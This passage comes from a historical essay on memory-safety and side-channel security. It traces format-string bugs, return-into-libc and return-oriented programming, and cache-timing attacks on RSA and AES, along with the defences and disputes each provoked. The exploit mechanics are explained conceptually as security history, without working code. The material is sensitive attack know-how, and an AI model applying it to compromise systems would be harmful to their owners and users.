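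Official descriptions settled on a broader term. Linux-Mandrake's *wu-ftpd update* (2000) explained on 2 July that attackers exploited the flaw much like a buffer overflow but that it was "actually an input validation problem". Five days later, CERT/CC used the same term in the title of *CERT Advisory CA-2000-13 Two Input Validation Problems In FTPD* (2000). The term was more accurate, but it suggested that programmers should check what visitors type. The repair doesn't require this, because visitors can safely type percent signs once `"%s"` is in place.

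### An evening with a search tool

Other people were already looking for the same mistake in other programs. On 26 June H D Moore reported that he had spent the weekend checking programs that run with special privileges, and described a "seemingly-unknown security issue". Many of them recorded failed logins with a function called `syslog`, which also accepts a format string, and passed the name the visitor had typed as that string. He withheld the programs' names until their maintainers had replied. Chris Evans thought this was pointless because attackers would search the source code. He had done so himself, and named two affected programs he had found in Red Hat Linux. He bet that the problem was widespread and that people would still be finding it in a few years.

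In early July de Raadt found that OpenBSD's own file server had the bug, in a call that sets a program's name in the system's list of running programs. His team rechecked all its formatting calls and found several that the earlier check had missed. ProFTPD also had a vulnerable call of this kind, even though Twillman had patched the program the previous September.

Bernstein thought that warning programmers would never work. He argued that the easiest way to use these functions was the wrong way, so every new programmer would add bugs faster than others could remove them. His remedy was a replacement function that accepted only format strings beginning with the letter X. A programmer who forgot the format string would see an error message the first time the program ran, instead of leaving a hole that only an attacker would notice.

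Dangerous text could also come from a program's translation database rather than from user input. *Format string bugs become a problem*, a news report by Leyden (2000), covered such an attack, found by the Argentine firm Core SDI. Many programs look up their messages in a database of translations and use the result as a format string, and on some systems an attacker could substitute their own database. Ivan Arce, the firm's president, said that such bugs "have been known for quite some time". Roy Hills of the security company NTA Monitor had not yet encountered one in the field, and he said the industry was waiting anxiously to see how serious they would become.

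On 26 September, Evans (2000) explained in *Format strings* how he had found the batch of format-string bugs, some of them serious, that he had just sent to Bugtraq. It had taken him one evening of searching source code for the word `syslog` and reading the results, and he had not even searched for `printf`. He assumed that attackers had a stock of unpublished exploits from similar searches, and he told maintainers to check their programs before someone like him publicized the bugs on Bugtraq. He gave no total, but his results showed that the bugs were common and easy to find.

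### scut's comparison

The member of TESO who had answered Hines published a long study the following March. scut (2001), in *Exploiting Format String Vulnerabilities*, wrote that the new class had "shocked the security community", and compared it with buffer overflows:

| | Buffer overflow | Format string |
|---|---|---|
| Public since | mid 1980s | June 1999 |
| Danger realised | 1990s | June 2000 |
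| Known exploits | several thousand | several dozen |
| Regarded as | a threat to security | a "programming bug" |
| Attack methods | highly developed | still simple |
| Difficulty of finding one | sometimes great | low |

scut's table gives no source for the June 1999 date, which doesn't match the Bugtraq record. That record starts with Twillman's patch in September, and Cowan and colleagues also named Twillman's discovery as the first they knew of. Neither account goes back as far as the C shell bug, which had been public for ten years by then. The table's entry "programming bug" describes opinion before June 2000 better than opinion in March 2001, by which time CERT/CC and several Linux vendors had issued warnings.

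scut also listed the nine format-string vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited most in 2000. He could give an age for six of them, and all six were more than two years old. The oldest had been in a remote-login program from Silicon Graphics for more than eight years.

His most useful idea was that format-string bugs are a "channeling problem", which arises when a system sends two kinds of information, usually data and commands, down the same channel and relies on special characters or signals to tell them apart. Old telephone networks carried their control tones on the same line as callers' voices, so a caller who played the right tones could control the line. Buffer overflows are harmful because the stack mixes data with return addresses in the same way. In a format string, only the percent sign separates text from directives. SQL injection fits the description just as well, though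 it is not on scut's list.

Classing format-string bugs as a channelling problem linked them to flaws that were already accepted, and it explained why a harmless-looking shortcut could be so dangerous. But the category is too general to help someone search a program for mistakes. According to scut, a channelling problem is not a security hole in itself but makes other bugs exploitable.

### Counting values and tracking text

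The first defences were tools that searched source code for the bug. On 7 July 2000, about two weeks after the wu-ftpd exploit, Alan DeKok announced PScan, which looked for calls that passed a variable as the format string and no values after it.

Two seemingly simple remedies had drawbacks. Removing `%n` would have violated the C standard and broken programs that used it properly. Allowing only fixed format strings would have broken the many programs that looked up translated messages.

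Cowan and colleagues presented FormatGuard in August 2001. When a programmer recompiled a program with it, each call to `printf` also passed along the number of values the programmer had supplied. A protective layer counted the directives in the format string and, if there were more directives than values, logged an attack and stopped the program. The method relies on attackers nearly always having to add directives that have no matching values.

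Cowan and colleagues tested FormatGuard against working exploits for eight vulnerable programs, and it stopped six. One of the two failures was wu-ftpd, the program that had first drawn wide attention to format-string bugs. It used its own version of `printf`, which FormatGuard did not cover. The company had used FormatGuard daily on its own machines since October 2000 with no false alarms. A single call to `printf` took about 37 per cent longer, but a program that did little except print formatted text slowed down by only 1.3 per cent. Preparing software was the larger burden, since about 70 of some 500 packages needed changes before they would compile, compared with two for StackGuard.

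In *Detecting Format String Vulnerabilities with Type Qualifiers* (2001), Shankar, Talwar, Foster and Wagner sought to find the bugs before a program ran. They argued that ordinary testing would miss many of them because the faulty calls often sit in error-handling code that rarely runs. Reading the code was also unreliable. In wu-ftpd, for example, the faulty call was in a different file from the function that used the format string, so neither looked wrong by itself.

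Their checker marks all data from outside the program as "tainted" and follows it through the code, so a variable that receives a copy of tainted text becomes tainted too. The checker warns wherever tainted text could be used as the format string in a call to a formatting function. The programmer labels only a few functions by hand, and the checker works out the rest.

On ten real programs, the checker gave 19 warnings, which exposed three bugs. Others had already reported all three, but Shankar and colleagues had not known about two of them beforehand. The checker gave no warnings for two programs in which human reviewers had found suspicious calls but could not tell whether they were dangerous. No run took much more than six minutes. A program that produced no warnings could still be unsafe, because the checker could lose track of text when a program converted it between certain types of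 data.

Compiler warnings were cruder but could reach far more people. GCC, the compiler for most free software, already had an undocumented option that warned about every variable format string, including the legitimate ones in translated programs. By 2001 Joseph Myers had added a warning specifically for `printf(text)`, but in a version not yet released. Cowan and colleagues objected that programmers didn't have to turn on such warnings or act on them. That was true, but they were also promoting their own product, which didn't depend on programmers' good habits.

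### Why it went quickly

FormatGuard and the taint checker were presented at the same conference, fourteen months after the wu-ftpd exploit. For buffer overflows, a little over nine years passed between the worm and StackGuard.

Twillman had given a convincing demonstration in 1999, so a demonstration alone can't be the whole explanation. But his attack needed an account on the machine and concerned only one program. The wu-ftpd exploit needed no account and worked on a much more common server. It was also a second example, in an unrelated program, so readers could see that the fault lay in a programming habit. *Hack Proofing Your Network*, a handbook from the following years, says that the shock came less from the number of exposed machines than from the discovery that bugs "previously thought to be benign" were exploitable.

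After that, the class was unusually easy to check. Anyone with source code could search it in an evening and find a fresh example, as Evans did, so people could be convinced without a difficult, unreliable exploit. The repair was a few characters long and did not slow programs down, so maintainers had little reason to resist it. Specialists also had experience and tools from working on buffer overflows. Cowan's group had already built one defence into a compiler, and the taint checker extended an existing research tool.

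Researchers were slower to extend the class to other programming languages. Perl, a language widely used for websites, has its own `printf`. *Format String Vulnerabilities in Perl Programs* (Christey, 2005) showed that it allows the same mistake, with different results. A malicious format string could fill a disk, change certain variables or shift values into the wrong places in a report. Christey had suspected the problem in June 2002 but at first found no vulnerable programs. Jean-loup Gailly independently reported one that September.

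In October 2002, Perl's developers approved a statement that the format-string issues were not "a substantial security hole in perl itself". The developer of one affected program pointed out that only people the program already trusted could exploit the flaw. Both objections had some merit under the threat model, and Christey's article remained unpublished for three years. He posted it on 2 December 2005, the day after Jack Louis announced a separate flaw in Perl that let an attacker use a malicious format string to change memory and run code. Christey warned that fixing the flaw Louis had announced would reduce the harm from these bugs but would not remove them, because Perl programs would still be using untrusted text as format strings.

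## Code reuse and return-oriented programming, 1997 to 2026

Buffer overflows and format-string bugs can both let an attacker overwrite a return address and so choose what the processor does next. In the classic attacks of the 1990s, the processor then ran instructions that the attacker had sent in as data. This suggested marking memory that holds data as non-executable, a mitigation that would work whatever the original bug was. The processor will not run anything in such memory, so an attacker who corrupts it cannot run their own code.

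This reasoning is weak because a program already contains plenty of instructions that the processor will run. Some specialists saw this before the protection was common, but they took ten years to find out how much an attacker could do with existing code.

Public expectations rose in 2004, when new processors and Windows were about to offer the protection together. AMD (2004) announced that the combination would "help render some viruses, specifically buffer overrun exploits, inoperable". Microsoft called its part Data Execution Prevention (DEP), and a Microsoft manager promised protection only against "certain" overflow attacks. Maynor (2005), in the conference talk *NX*, recalled less careful press reports that the technology would stop hackers and worms "in their tracks". Kubicki (2004), in *A bit about the NX bit; Virus Protection Woes*, was already warning of "several layers of false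 security", since the feature stopped only some overflows.

### The patch author's warning

In June 1997, members of the Linux kernel mailing list discussed whether to add a patch from the pseudonymous programmer Solar Designer to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The patch made the stack non-executable, but one contributor pointed out that an attacker could still overwrite a return address with the location of a useful function in libc, the standard C library, which nearly every Unix program loads. This method became known as return-into-libc. The contributor also feared the patch might reduce security, because "lots of people believe it solves the problems" and would pay less attention to old, buggy programs.

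In the hotel example, the porter obeys only notes in the manager's handwriting. Return-into-libc is like a guest slipping one of the manager's old notes, complete and unaltered, back into the pile.

Solar Designer agreed that this would work. Two days later, in *Non-executable stack patch* (1997), he called his patch "by no means a complete solution". He still thought it useful, because an attacker had to know exactly which version of libc the victim was running. A malicious web page written for the wrong version would crash the visitor's browser, and he asked how many times the visitor would try the page again.

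In August, Solar Designer (1997) posted two working attacks on Bugtraq, both against known overflows in ordinary Linux programs. The post, *Getting around non-executable stack (and fix)*, also included an improved patch, which loaded libraries at addresses containing a zero byte. Many C functions stop copying text when they reach a zero, so an attacker usually could not send anything after such an address. He advised people to fix the flaws they knew about and use the patch as extra protection against the ones they didn't. When others found ways past the new version too, he replied with a three-question FAQ, in which he said that people could bypass the patch, that there was still a reason to use it, and that they should still fix known overflows.

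A year after the Bugtraq post, Linux creator Linus Torvalds gave return-into-libc as a reason to reject the patch. Alan Cox, another leading kernel developer, had said that he had run the patch for months and that some Internet providers used it on their machines. Torvalds asked what Cox would do when somebody wrote an attack that pointed the return address into library code, after which "your precious patch does nothing at all for you". Torvalds described this as a future possibility, though Solar Designer had published such attacks the previous summer. In another message, quoted in a later reply, Torvalds said the patch added "nada, zero, zilch" to real security.

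The people in this argument disagreed about whether a mitigation is worth having if a capable attacker can get round it, though none of them denied that code reuse worked. The value of such a mitigation depends on how much extra work the attacker has to do.

### Longer chains and smaller pieces

McDonald (1999), in *Defeating Solaris/SPARC Non-Executable Stack Protection*, adapted return-into-libc to Sun's Solaris system, whose SPARC processors are very different from the x86 processors in most PCs. An attacker could easily call one library function this way, but calling several in a row was still awkward because each needed its own input in the right place on the stack.

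Nergal (2001), in *Advanced return-into-lib(c) exploits (PaX case study)*, explained how to call any number of functions in sequence. He targeted PaX, a Linux patch that made all data memory non-executable, whereas Solar Designer's patch had covered only the stack. A program can request memory that is both writable and executable from the operating system. An attacker could call library functions in sequence to make that request, copy in new code and run it, so PaX had only added a preliminary stage to the old attack.

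Nergal acknowledged that others had published similar ideas, but wrote that the information was scattered, usually specific to one platform, and "by no means the common knowledge". More than two years before AMD's announcement, he also expected the techniques to work against protections built into hardware. By then PaX had started using address-space layout randomization (ASLR), which loads libraries at random addresses so that an attacker does not know where to find the functions.

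AMD's 64-bit processors seemed at first to offer some protection against return-into-libc. On older x86 chips, functions took their inputs from the stack, which the attacker controlled. Under the new conventions, Linux functions took their first few inputs from registers, small storage slots in the processor. Krahmer (2005) got round this in *x86-64 buffer overflow exploits and the borrowed code chunks exploitation technique* by using short fragments from the ends of existing functions. A fragment might only move a value from the stack into a register and then return into the next fragment. Once the registers held the right values, the attacker could call a library function as before.

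Krahmer tested the method over a network against a server he had written with a deliberate flaw, and built a tool that found fragments automatically. He saw no reason it would not work on other processors, including SPARC. He concluded that "overflows are not dead," and he too thought the technique was probably not entirely new.

### What Shacham added

By 2005, specialists knew that attackers could reuse code. Processor makers and operating-system developers adopted non-executable memory anyway. *The Geometry of Innocent Flesh on the Bone* (Shacham, 2007) gave two reasons why people had thought this worthwhile. First, return-into-libc seemed to allow only a fixed list of function calls, with no way to choose between actions or repeat them as an ordinary program does. Second, an attacker could call only the functions in the library, so removing dangerous ones might limit the damage.

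Shacham showed that both beliefs were wrong. He used only code fragments, usually two or three instructions long and each ending in a return, and called no library functions. He grouped the fragments into "gadgets", each of which did one small job, such as fetching a number from memory, adding two numbers, or choosing where to continue based on a result. Together the gadgets were Turing-complete, meaning they could carry out any computation given enough time and memory. He named the method return-oriented programming (ROP).

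This corresponds to the cut-up note in the hotel example. Someone who can reuse only whole notes is limited to orders the manager once gave, and the manager can destroy every note about room keys. Cutting out single words lets that person write an order she never gave, and destroying a few notes doesn't prevent this because the useful words also appear in harmless ones.

Some of Shacham's fragments were instructions that no programmer or compiler had written. Instructions on x86 processors vary in length and have no gaps between them, so a processor that starts in the middle of one will often read the remaining bytes as a different valid instruction. Shacham compared this to English printed without spaces, in which a reader who starts at the wrong letter finds "head" inside "the address". In the part of libc he analysed, he found 5,483 bytes with the value that stands for a return, of which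 3,429 were real return instructions and 2,054, more than a third, belonged to something else.

Changes to the compiler could have removed most of the accidental returns, with some loss of speed. Shacham pointed out that an attacker could still start in the middle of an instruction and continue to a genuine return. Krahmer had already shown that fragments can begin in the middle of an instruction, and pointed out that this would weaken one countermeasure. Shacham based a general method on this observation.

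His evidence was narrower than his claim. He had built gadgets from one version of one library, and conjectured that any sufficiently large body of x86 code would contain enough fragments to build them. He ran the full attack on a small program he had written to be vulnerable, with the library loaded at an address he had chosen. The attack showed that the idea was sound, but a sceptic could still ask whether it would work elsewhere and why an attacker would bother.

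### A quirk of one processor?

The next paper from Shacham's university, *When Good Instructions Go Bad* (Buchanan, Roemer and colleagues, 2008), was written to answer both objections. It conceded that ROP looked like a minor extension of return-into-libc that relied on an "arcane side-effect" of x86 and was painful to carry out, "yielding little real threat". It didn't name anyone who held this view, so the evidence for the doubt comes mainly from people who were trying to refute it.

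Shacham had helped create the doubt about processors. In 2007 he wrote that his method used the properties of x86 "in an essential way", and that processors with fixed-length instructions had no hidden instructions of this kind. But he also suggested that attackers might find enough fragments among the ordinary endings of functions. According to UC San Diego's *Good Code, Bad Computations* (2008), two graduate students, Erik Buchanan and Ryan Roemer, heard him list open questions in a guest lecture and took up the subject as a class project.

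They chose SPARC, which was a severe test because every SPARC instruction is four bytes long and the processor cannot start in the middle of one. All their fragments therefore had to be sequences of instructions that the compiler had generated. The Solaris C library was about 1.3 megabytes and contained more than 4,000 function endings, from which they built another Turing-complete set of gadgets. They also wrote a compiler that translated programs in a simple language into chains of gadgets, which answered the objection that the work was too laborious.

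The SPARC result showed that hidden instructions made the technique easier but were not necessary. Success on two processors did not prove that it would work on all of them, but the two were so different that a quirk of one design was no longer a plausible explanation. In *Return-Oriented Programming* (2012), Roemer, Buchanan and colleagues listed four more processor families to which researchers had extended the technique, including ARM, which most phones use.

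### A voting machine bought at auction

The Sequoia AVC Advantage was an electronic voting machine designed in the early 1980s and still in use in New Jersey and Louisiana in 2009. It kept its software in read-only chips, and a circuit stopped the processor from taking instructions from any other memory. Nergal had switched off such protection on Linux by sending a request to the operating system, but an attacker could not do that on this machine.

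Checkoway, Feldman and colleagues, in *Can DREs Provide Long-Lasting Security?*, showed that ROP could nevertheless change an election result on this machine. A North Carolina county had paid $5,200 each for its machines in 1997, and a computer scientist bought five for $82 in total when the county later auctioned them off. The group had no source code and no documentation beyond what was on the maker's website, so they worked out the design by examining the hardware and the software in its chips. They found a buffer overflow in how the machine read one type of memory cartridge, then built a Turing-complete set of gadgets from 16 kilobytes of the machine's own code and data, far less than earlier studies had used.

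They developed the attack almost entirely in a simulator, and it worked the first time they tried it on a real machine. It could move any chosen share of the votes from one candidate to another. The project took less than 16 person-months, and they estimated that repeating it would cost about $100,000. The attacker needed access to a machine the night before an election, which the group considered realistic because officials often left machines unattended.

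The voting machine was a far more convincing demonstration than Shacham's test program. It was a real product whose designers had blocked injected code in hardware. Vendors often complained that researchers had unrealistic access, and the group addressed this by using only what an outsider could buy or work out. The result also reached people outside the field, and UC San Diego advertised a national radio interview with Shacham about it.

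Roemer and colleagues wrote in 2012 that their own result, Turing-completeness without injected code, is "irrelevant as a practical matter" on ordinary computers. An attacker there needs only enough borrowed code to make some memory executable, and can then run injected code. Full ROP matters on systems where nobody can change the memory protection, such as the voting machine and the iPhone of that period. They added that if "return-oriented programming" simply meant reusing code, the credit belonged to Solar Designer, Nergal, Krahmer and others.

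### When attackers began to use it

Criminals were using ROP by September 2010. That month Microsoft's *Use EMET 2.0 to block Adobe Reader and Acrobat 0-day exploit* (2010) described an attack on real victims that used ROP to get past DEP. The Register (2010) reported that the technique had drawn attention at that year's Pwn2Own hacking contest and was becoming a regular part of real attacks. In October Baumgartner (2010) presented an analysis of another malicious PDF, labelled "Phoenix", which evaded DEP with a chain of 15 returns.

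An analyst had predicted on Securelist's *Adobe Reader zero-day attack* page that ROP would become more common as more people moved to Windows 7. The analyst credited ROP with defeating both DEP and ASLR. Microsoft explained more precisely that ASLR should normally have prevented the attack, but Adobe's product included one library without ASLR enabled, so the attacker knew where that library's code would be.

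The Honeynet Project's *Is that PDF so scary?* (2010) said the attack was not new in the wild and was return-into-libc under another name, "but cool guys now call it ROP". It explained that the attack used a few functions and code fragments to obtain executable memory, then ran ordinary injected code there. The attack did closely resemble what Nergal had described nine years earlier. It used small pieces of code as Krahmer and Shacham had, but didn't need the arbitrary computation that made Shacham's result remarkable. If all code reuse counts as ROP, then its first use in real attacks came before 2010.

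The delay probably had more to do with attackers not needing the technique than with their not knowing about it. While many victims ran systems without DEP, attackers could use injected code, which was simpler. As DEP spread, they had a reason to learn a technique that had been public for years.

### Weird machines

ROP also prompted a more general account of exploits. In 2011 Sergey Bratus and colleagues described exploitation as programming a "weird machine", an unintended computer that exists inside software because of its flaws. The attacker's input is the program, and the machine's instructions are whatever the flawed software can be made to do. These instructions are gadgets in ROP and the directives that `printf` interprets in a format-string attack.

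Thomas Dullien, who had reviewed Krahmer's paper under the name Halvar Flake, made the idea more precise in 2017. The machine the programmer intended has a limited set of states and rules for moving between them. A real processor running the program can also enter states that correspond to nothing in the intended machine, for example after an overflow has changed a stored address. The code keeps running, but it now turns one meaningless state into another. An attacker exploits the program by getting it into such a state and then choosing inputs that make it break a security rule.

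This explains why blocking injected code could never have been enough, since the attacker needs control over a computation and injecting new instructions is only the most convenient way to get it. This also explains why unrelated bugs often have the same consequences, since several kinds of flaw can let an attacker program the same weird machine.

Dullien also used the theory to prove a small program safe. He compared two versions of a program that stored secrets under passwords, assuming an attacker who could change any single bit of its memory once. The attacker could exploit the version that linked its records with stored addresses. The other version kept its records in a plain table, and Dullien proved that changing a bit gave the attacker no meaningful advantage. Such proofs are much harder for programs of realistic size.

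The theory is little help in predicting where the next class of vulnerability will appear. It doesn't identify the programming habits that let attackers into a weird machine, or show how much work a particular exploit will take. Dullien's model also treated the processor as a reliable device that works as its manual describes, which left out the behaviour behind the speculative-execution flaws made public in January 2018.

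### Defending the order of execution

Martín Abadi and three colleagues published the most direct answer to ROP in 2005, before Shacham named the attack. Their method, control-flow integrity, checks where a program goes next instead of where its instructions came from. A tool works out in advance which jumps and returns the program can legitimately make, and adds checks that stop it if it tries any other. In the hotel example, the manager would give the porter a list of which task may follow which, so a cut-up note in her handwriting would fail if it sent him from the laundry to the key cabinet.

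Roemer and colleagues recommended this approach in 2012 and judged its overhead acceptable for many applications. It was harder to adopt than non-executable memory, though, because the tool has to analyze each program's structure. An attacker can stay within a list of permitted moves that is too generous, while a list that is too strict stops legitimate programs from working.

Researchers also tried defences with less overhead that looked for ROP's unusual use of return instructions. *Return-Oriented Programming without Returns*, by Checkoway, Davi and colleagues, showed that other instructions could link the fragments just as well on both x86 and ARM, so attackers could avoid the returns these defences looked for.

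In 2011 Microsoft announced the BlueHat Prize, with a first prize of $200,000, for new ways to stop attackers from exploiting memory flaws. The rules did not single out ROP, but all three finalists targeted it. Vasilis Pappas, a doctoral student at Columbia University, won in 2012 with a system that checked the processor's record of recent jumps for suspicious patterns. Ars Technica's *New Microsoft security defense to take aim at potent exploit technique* (2012) reported that Microsoft planned to adopt new defences against ROP, which attackers were using "increasingly". In 2014 researchers showed how to disguise a chain of fragments so that detectors like Pappas's would miss it.

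Later defences protected the return address. A shadow stack is a second list of return addresses, kept in memory that ordinary instructions cannot change. When a function finishes, the processor compares the two copies of its return address and stops the program if they differ. Intel and AMD have sold processors with shadow stacks since 2020. Pointer authentication, which Apple has used in iPhones since 2018, adds a short cryptographic code to an address when the program stores it and checks the code before the program uses the address. Both defences can catch changes to the return address that StackGuard's canary could not, since the canary detected only overflows that overwrote it.

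By 2025 most new PCs had processors with shadow stacks, but many programs did not use them that year or in 2026. The protection works only if the software is compatible and the operating system turns it on. Windows began supporting shadow stacks for ordinary programs in 2020. Linux added support on x86 in 2023 and for Arm's version in January 2025. The main Linux C library added x86 support in 2024 but left the protection off by default. Shadow stacks also protect only function returns, so they need to be combined with some form of control-flow integrity to cover other kinds of jump.

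Non-executable memory has remained in use throughout, and it is what forces attackers to reuse code. Microsoft found that the number of remotely exploitable flaws in its products that attackers used fell by 70 per cent between 2010 and 2013, and thought that improved mitigations such as DEP and ASLR were the likely reason. The figures can't separate the effect of DEP from that of ASLR or other changes in those years, and the company was assessing its own work. Even so, they fit Solar Designer's view of a partial defence better than Torvalds's.

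### A general result or a striking attack

The first demonstrations of code reuse were not enough to establish it as a general problem. Solar Designer's 1997 attacks worked on real programs, and Nergal's article showed how to get injected code running despite PaX. People could still regard these as clever exceptions to a useful rule, and hope to deal with them by moving a library or removing a function. Shacham's result ended that hope for researchers, because it suggested that any large enough body of code could supply the parts for any computation, which made removing particular functions pointless. Within four years, researchers had extended the technique to several other processors and proposed at least five defences against it.

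Companies seem to have responded more to attacks than to research. Control-flow integrity was available from 2005 and Shacham's paper from 2007, but Microsoft announced its prize only in 2011, after the Pwn2Own contest and the Adobe attack. It shipped its own limited form of control-flow integrity for Windows in 2014. Product development is slow, and some of this work may have begun before the attacks became public, so the order of events is only suggestive. But the attacks that preceded the spending used a few fragments of existing code to switch off one protection, which was all an attacker on Windows needed, so they did not depend on Shacham's most general claim.

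## Timing leaks and memory faults in hardware, 1973 to 2017

Buffer overflows and format-string bugs are mistakes in programs, and return-oriented programming needs such a mistake to start. But a program with no mistakes can still leak a secret through the hardware it runs on, for instance if the hardware takes slightly longer to process some keys than others. Researchers described such leaks in 1973 and demonstrated them repeatedly from 1995. Intel and Linux developers mostly left the problem to encryption software developers. In 2018, the Spectre and Meltdown attacks used the same leaks to extract secrets from processors.

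### Lampson's confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer could run someone else's program on private data without the program passing that data to its owner. A tax program, for example, needs to know the customer's income. Lampson assumed that the computer's ordinary access controls worked, and listed ways the data could still leak. The program could save the data in a file for its owner to collect, or encode a few bits of it in the customer's bill. It could also alternate between heavy and light work, so that another program could read the message from changes in the machine's speed. Lampson called this last method a covert channel, meaning a channel "not intended for information transfer at all".

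Even a tiny effect on the machine's speed would be enough to leak data, because the sender could repeat the message until it got through, and the customer would probably never find out. Lampson thought an operating system could block these channels by slowing programs down or adding pointless disk accesses, but he warned that this might be very inefficient. He suggested limiting how fast data could leak as a less wasteful alternative. Two years later Steven Lipner concluded that closing covert channels would slow systems unreasonably.

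From 1985, the US Defense Department's criteria required makers of the more highly rated secure systems to look for covert channels. Commercial vendors had less reason to care, since the threat model assumed a malicious program already running on the machine and an accomplice receiving its signals. *Timing Channel Threatens RSA Security* (1995), a report in the IEEE security newsletter *Cipher*, said that most vendors and many security specialists had typically dismissed covert timing channels as insignificant. That was defensible when an attack needed both the program and the accomplice, but much less so for side channels, in which a legitimate program leaks information by accident.

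Also in 1995, Olin Sibert, Phillip Porras and Robert Lindell published a study of security pitfalls in Intel's 80x86 processors. They warned that the cache, a small, fast memory inside the processor, could serve as a covert timing channel. They also collected reported errors in the chips and argued that hardware received far less scrutiny than software, which was becoming harder to justify as processors grew more complex. The following April, a contributor to the Cypherpunks mailing list recalled from the study that Intel had published fewer bug reports for each new model and none for the Pentium. The researchers had apparently wondered whether Intel considered the reports confidential.

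### Kocher's timing attack

In December 1995 Paul Kocher, a 22-year-old consultant, showed that a program not designed to leak data could still leak an entire key. He attacked the step that raises a number to a secret power, which is central to RSA and Diffie-Hellman, two of the most widely used kinds of cryptography. Simple software works through the power one binary digit at a time and does an extra multiplication whenever the digit is 1. That multiplication takes slightly longer for some messages than for others.

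An attacker who knows the messages and the total times can therefore test a guess about one digit by checking whether it explains some of the variation in the times, then move on to the next digit. A 256-digit secret has 2<sup>256</sup> possible values, too many to try, but this method needs only a few hundred small decisions. In *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems*, Kocher acknowledged that timing might naturally seem to reveal only a little, such as how many of the digits were 1s.

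His evidence was good but limited. He timed a free software toolkit on a 120-MHz Pentium, and with 250 timings he could tell a right guess from a wrong one about 88 per cent of the time. He could detect and correct a wrong guess because his later predictions then stopped matching the measured times. He had not broken into a working product over a network, and his attacks on a common, faster way of computing RSA were still theoretical.

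Specialists accepted Kocher's timing attack almost at once. In *Announce*, Kocher (1995) listed people who had already seen the work, including Martin Hellman and Ron Rivest, who had helped invent two of the affected systems. Netscape had paid Kocher a $1,000 bug bounty. Six weeks after the news broke, Kaliski confirmed in *Timing Attacks on Cryptosystems* that products from his own company, RSA Data Security, were potentially at risk. He wrote that people had known the concept for years, but that earlier attacks had recovered only part of a key or needed the timing of individual steps.

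The company was already adding a defence called blinding, which Rivest had suggested. The software multiplies each message by a secret random number before the calculation and removes its effect afterwards, so an attacker can no longer predict which messages will be slow. Blinding adds little computation, and anyone could check Kocher's reasoning on paper, which probably explains much of the quick response.

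But blinding protected only this kind of calculation, and only where programmers used it. In 2003 David Brumley and Dan Boneh extracted private keys over a local network from a web server that used OpenSSL, a popular encryption library that supported blinding but left it off by default. Kocher had also warned that ciphers that use lookup tables might leak information through the cache, but this warning received less attention.

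### What a cache reveals

A processor keeps copies of recently used data in its cache because main memory is slow. *Efficient Cache Attacks on AES, and Countermeasures* (Tromer, Osvik and Shamir, 2009) gives fetch times of about 0.3 nanoseconds from the fastest cache and 50 to 150 nanoseconds from main memory. Programs running on the same processor share the cache but cannot read each other's private data in it.

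Suppose a program reads item A if a secret bit is 0 and item B if it is 1. Another program, which is also allowed to read A, then fetches it:

- If the secret bit was 0, A is in the cache and arrives in about 0.3 nanoseconds.
- If the secret bit was 1, A comes from main memory and takes about 100 nanoseconds.

The second program can't read the bit directly, but it can infer it from a delay about 300 times longer. In the hotel example, the porter keeps the last few files he used on his desk and the rest in the cellar. A guest who asks for the theatre listings and gets them at once learns that someone else asked for them recently. Programs that share no data can also learn about each other, because cache space is limited and one program's data pushes out another's.

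In 1992, Wei-Ming Hu considered using the cache as a covert channel, according to Tromer and colleagues. By 2005, three groups had independently used the cache to steal keys from programs that were not cooperating with the attacker.

### Three attacks in 2005

AES, the US encryption standard since 2001, was an obvious target for timing attacks because fast AES software looks up values in tables at positions that depend on the key. NIST had considered the risk when it chose the cipher and judged table lookups "not vulnerable to timing attacks". In *AES timing variability at a glance*, Bernstein rejected the claim that lookups could easily take constant time and published pictures of the timing variation on five kinds of processor.

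In April 2005, Bernstein announced in *Successful remote AES key extraction* (2005) that he had recovered a complete AES key from a server on another computer. He later explained in *AES cache timing attack* (2005) that the timings gave him 105 of the key's 128 bits, and that he found the rest by trying the remaining 2<sup>23</sup> possibilities, about eight million. The conditions favored him because he had written the server himself and it reported its encryption times to him. He also needed measurements from an identical machine with a known key.

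On the Usenet group where Bernstein announced the attack, Tom St Denis called it "entirely impractical" because delays on a real network would swamp such small timing differences. Bernstein answered that an attacker could average out the noise by sending more packets. St Denis also thought the attacker had to choose the messages, then apologized when he realized he had misread the paper. David Wagner, a Berkeley cryptographer, found the work "scary" but asked how much effort it would take to attack a more typical server. Elsewhere, Peter Gutmann objected that the server was custom-written to help the attacker, and Finney (2005), in *AES cache timing attack*, replied that the code encrypted random input, not messages the attacker chose.

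The doubts about Bernstein's attack were partly justified. His first demonstration was artificial, and when Tromer and colleagues tried his program against Linux's disk encryption, it found no signal in ten hours. But the leak was real, and the Tromer group's own attack, first announced in 2005, recovered the full key from the same system after 800 writes to the disk, 65 milliseconds of measurements and three seconds of analysis. The attacker needed only permission to run an ordinary program on the machine and write to a file on the encrypted disk. Another version worked without the attacker knowing what the victim was encrypting.

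The third attack, in Percival's *Cache Missing for Fun and Profit*, was on RSA. It used hyper-threading, a feature of Intel's Pentium 4 that lets two programs run on one processor at the same time and share its caches. Percival's spy program watched the cache while OpenSSL signed a message with a 1,024-bit key. The pattern of cache use revealed about 310 of the 512 bits in each of two secret numbers, enough to work out the whole key easily. Percival had started the spy program first and kept other activity on the machine to a minimum. Without those precautions, he wrote, an attacker might need several attempts.

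### The replies to Percival

Percival told FreeBSD's security team about the flaw at the end of 2004 and contacted other vendors, including Intel, early the next year. On 13 May 2005 he announced it publicly but held back the details for fifteen hours. Linux developers were already discussing it in *Hyper-Threading Vulnerability*, a thread started by Micsko (2005). Jeff Garzik complained there that nobody had seen any "information proving that a problem exists". His objection was fair at the time, because Percival's paper did not appear until later that day.

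Intel did not dispute that the attack worked. Its spokesman, Howard High, told Spooner (*Student Raises the Specter of an Attack on Intel Chips*, 2005) that the company had tested its own and competitors' chips and found the same problem wherever threads shared a cache. But High added that "the system has to already have been compromised", and that an intruder who had got that far had easier options.

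That argument was sound for a home computer with one user but wrong for a shared server, where the attacker could be a paying customer with an ordinary account. Percival pointed out that one customer could steal the keys protecting other customers' websites. Operating systems for such servers are supposed to protect users from each other, so their threat model normally includes an attacker with an account.

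The argument over where to fix the problem was more evenly balanced. High said that software was usually the best place, and Intel had no immediate plans to change its chips. Andi Kleen, a Linux developer, wanted encryption software to use the cache in the same way for every key, and thought that disabling hyper-threading would throw out "the baby with the bath water". Alan Cox added that the software would also have to access the same parts of the cache in the same order. Percival also recommended rewriting encryption libraries, and estimated that RSA might slow down by as little as 10 per cent, but he argued that there were too many libraries to fix quickly, so the first fix should be in operating systems.

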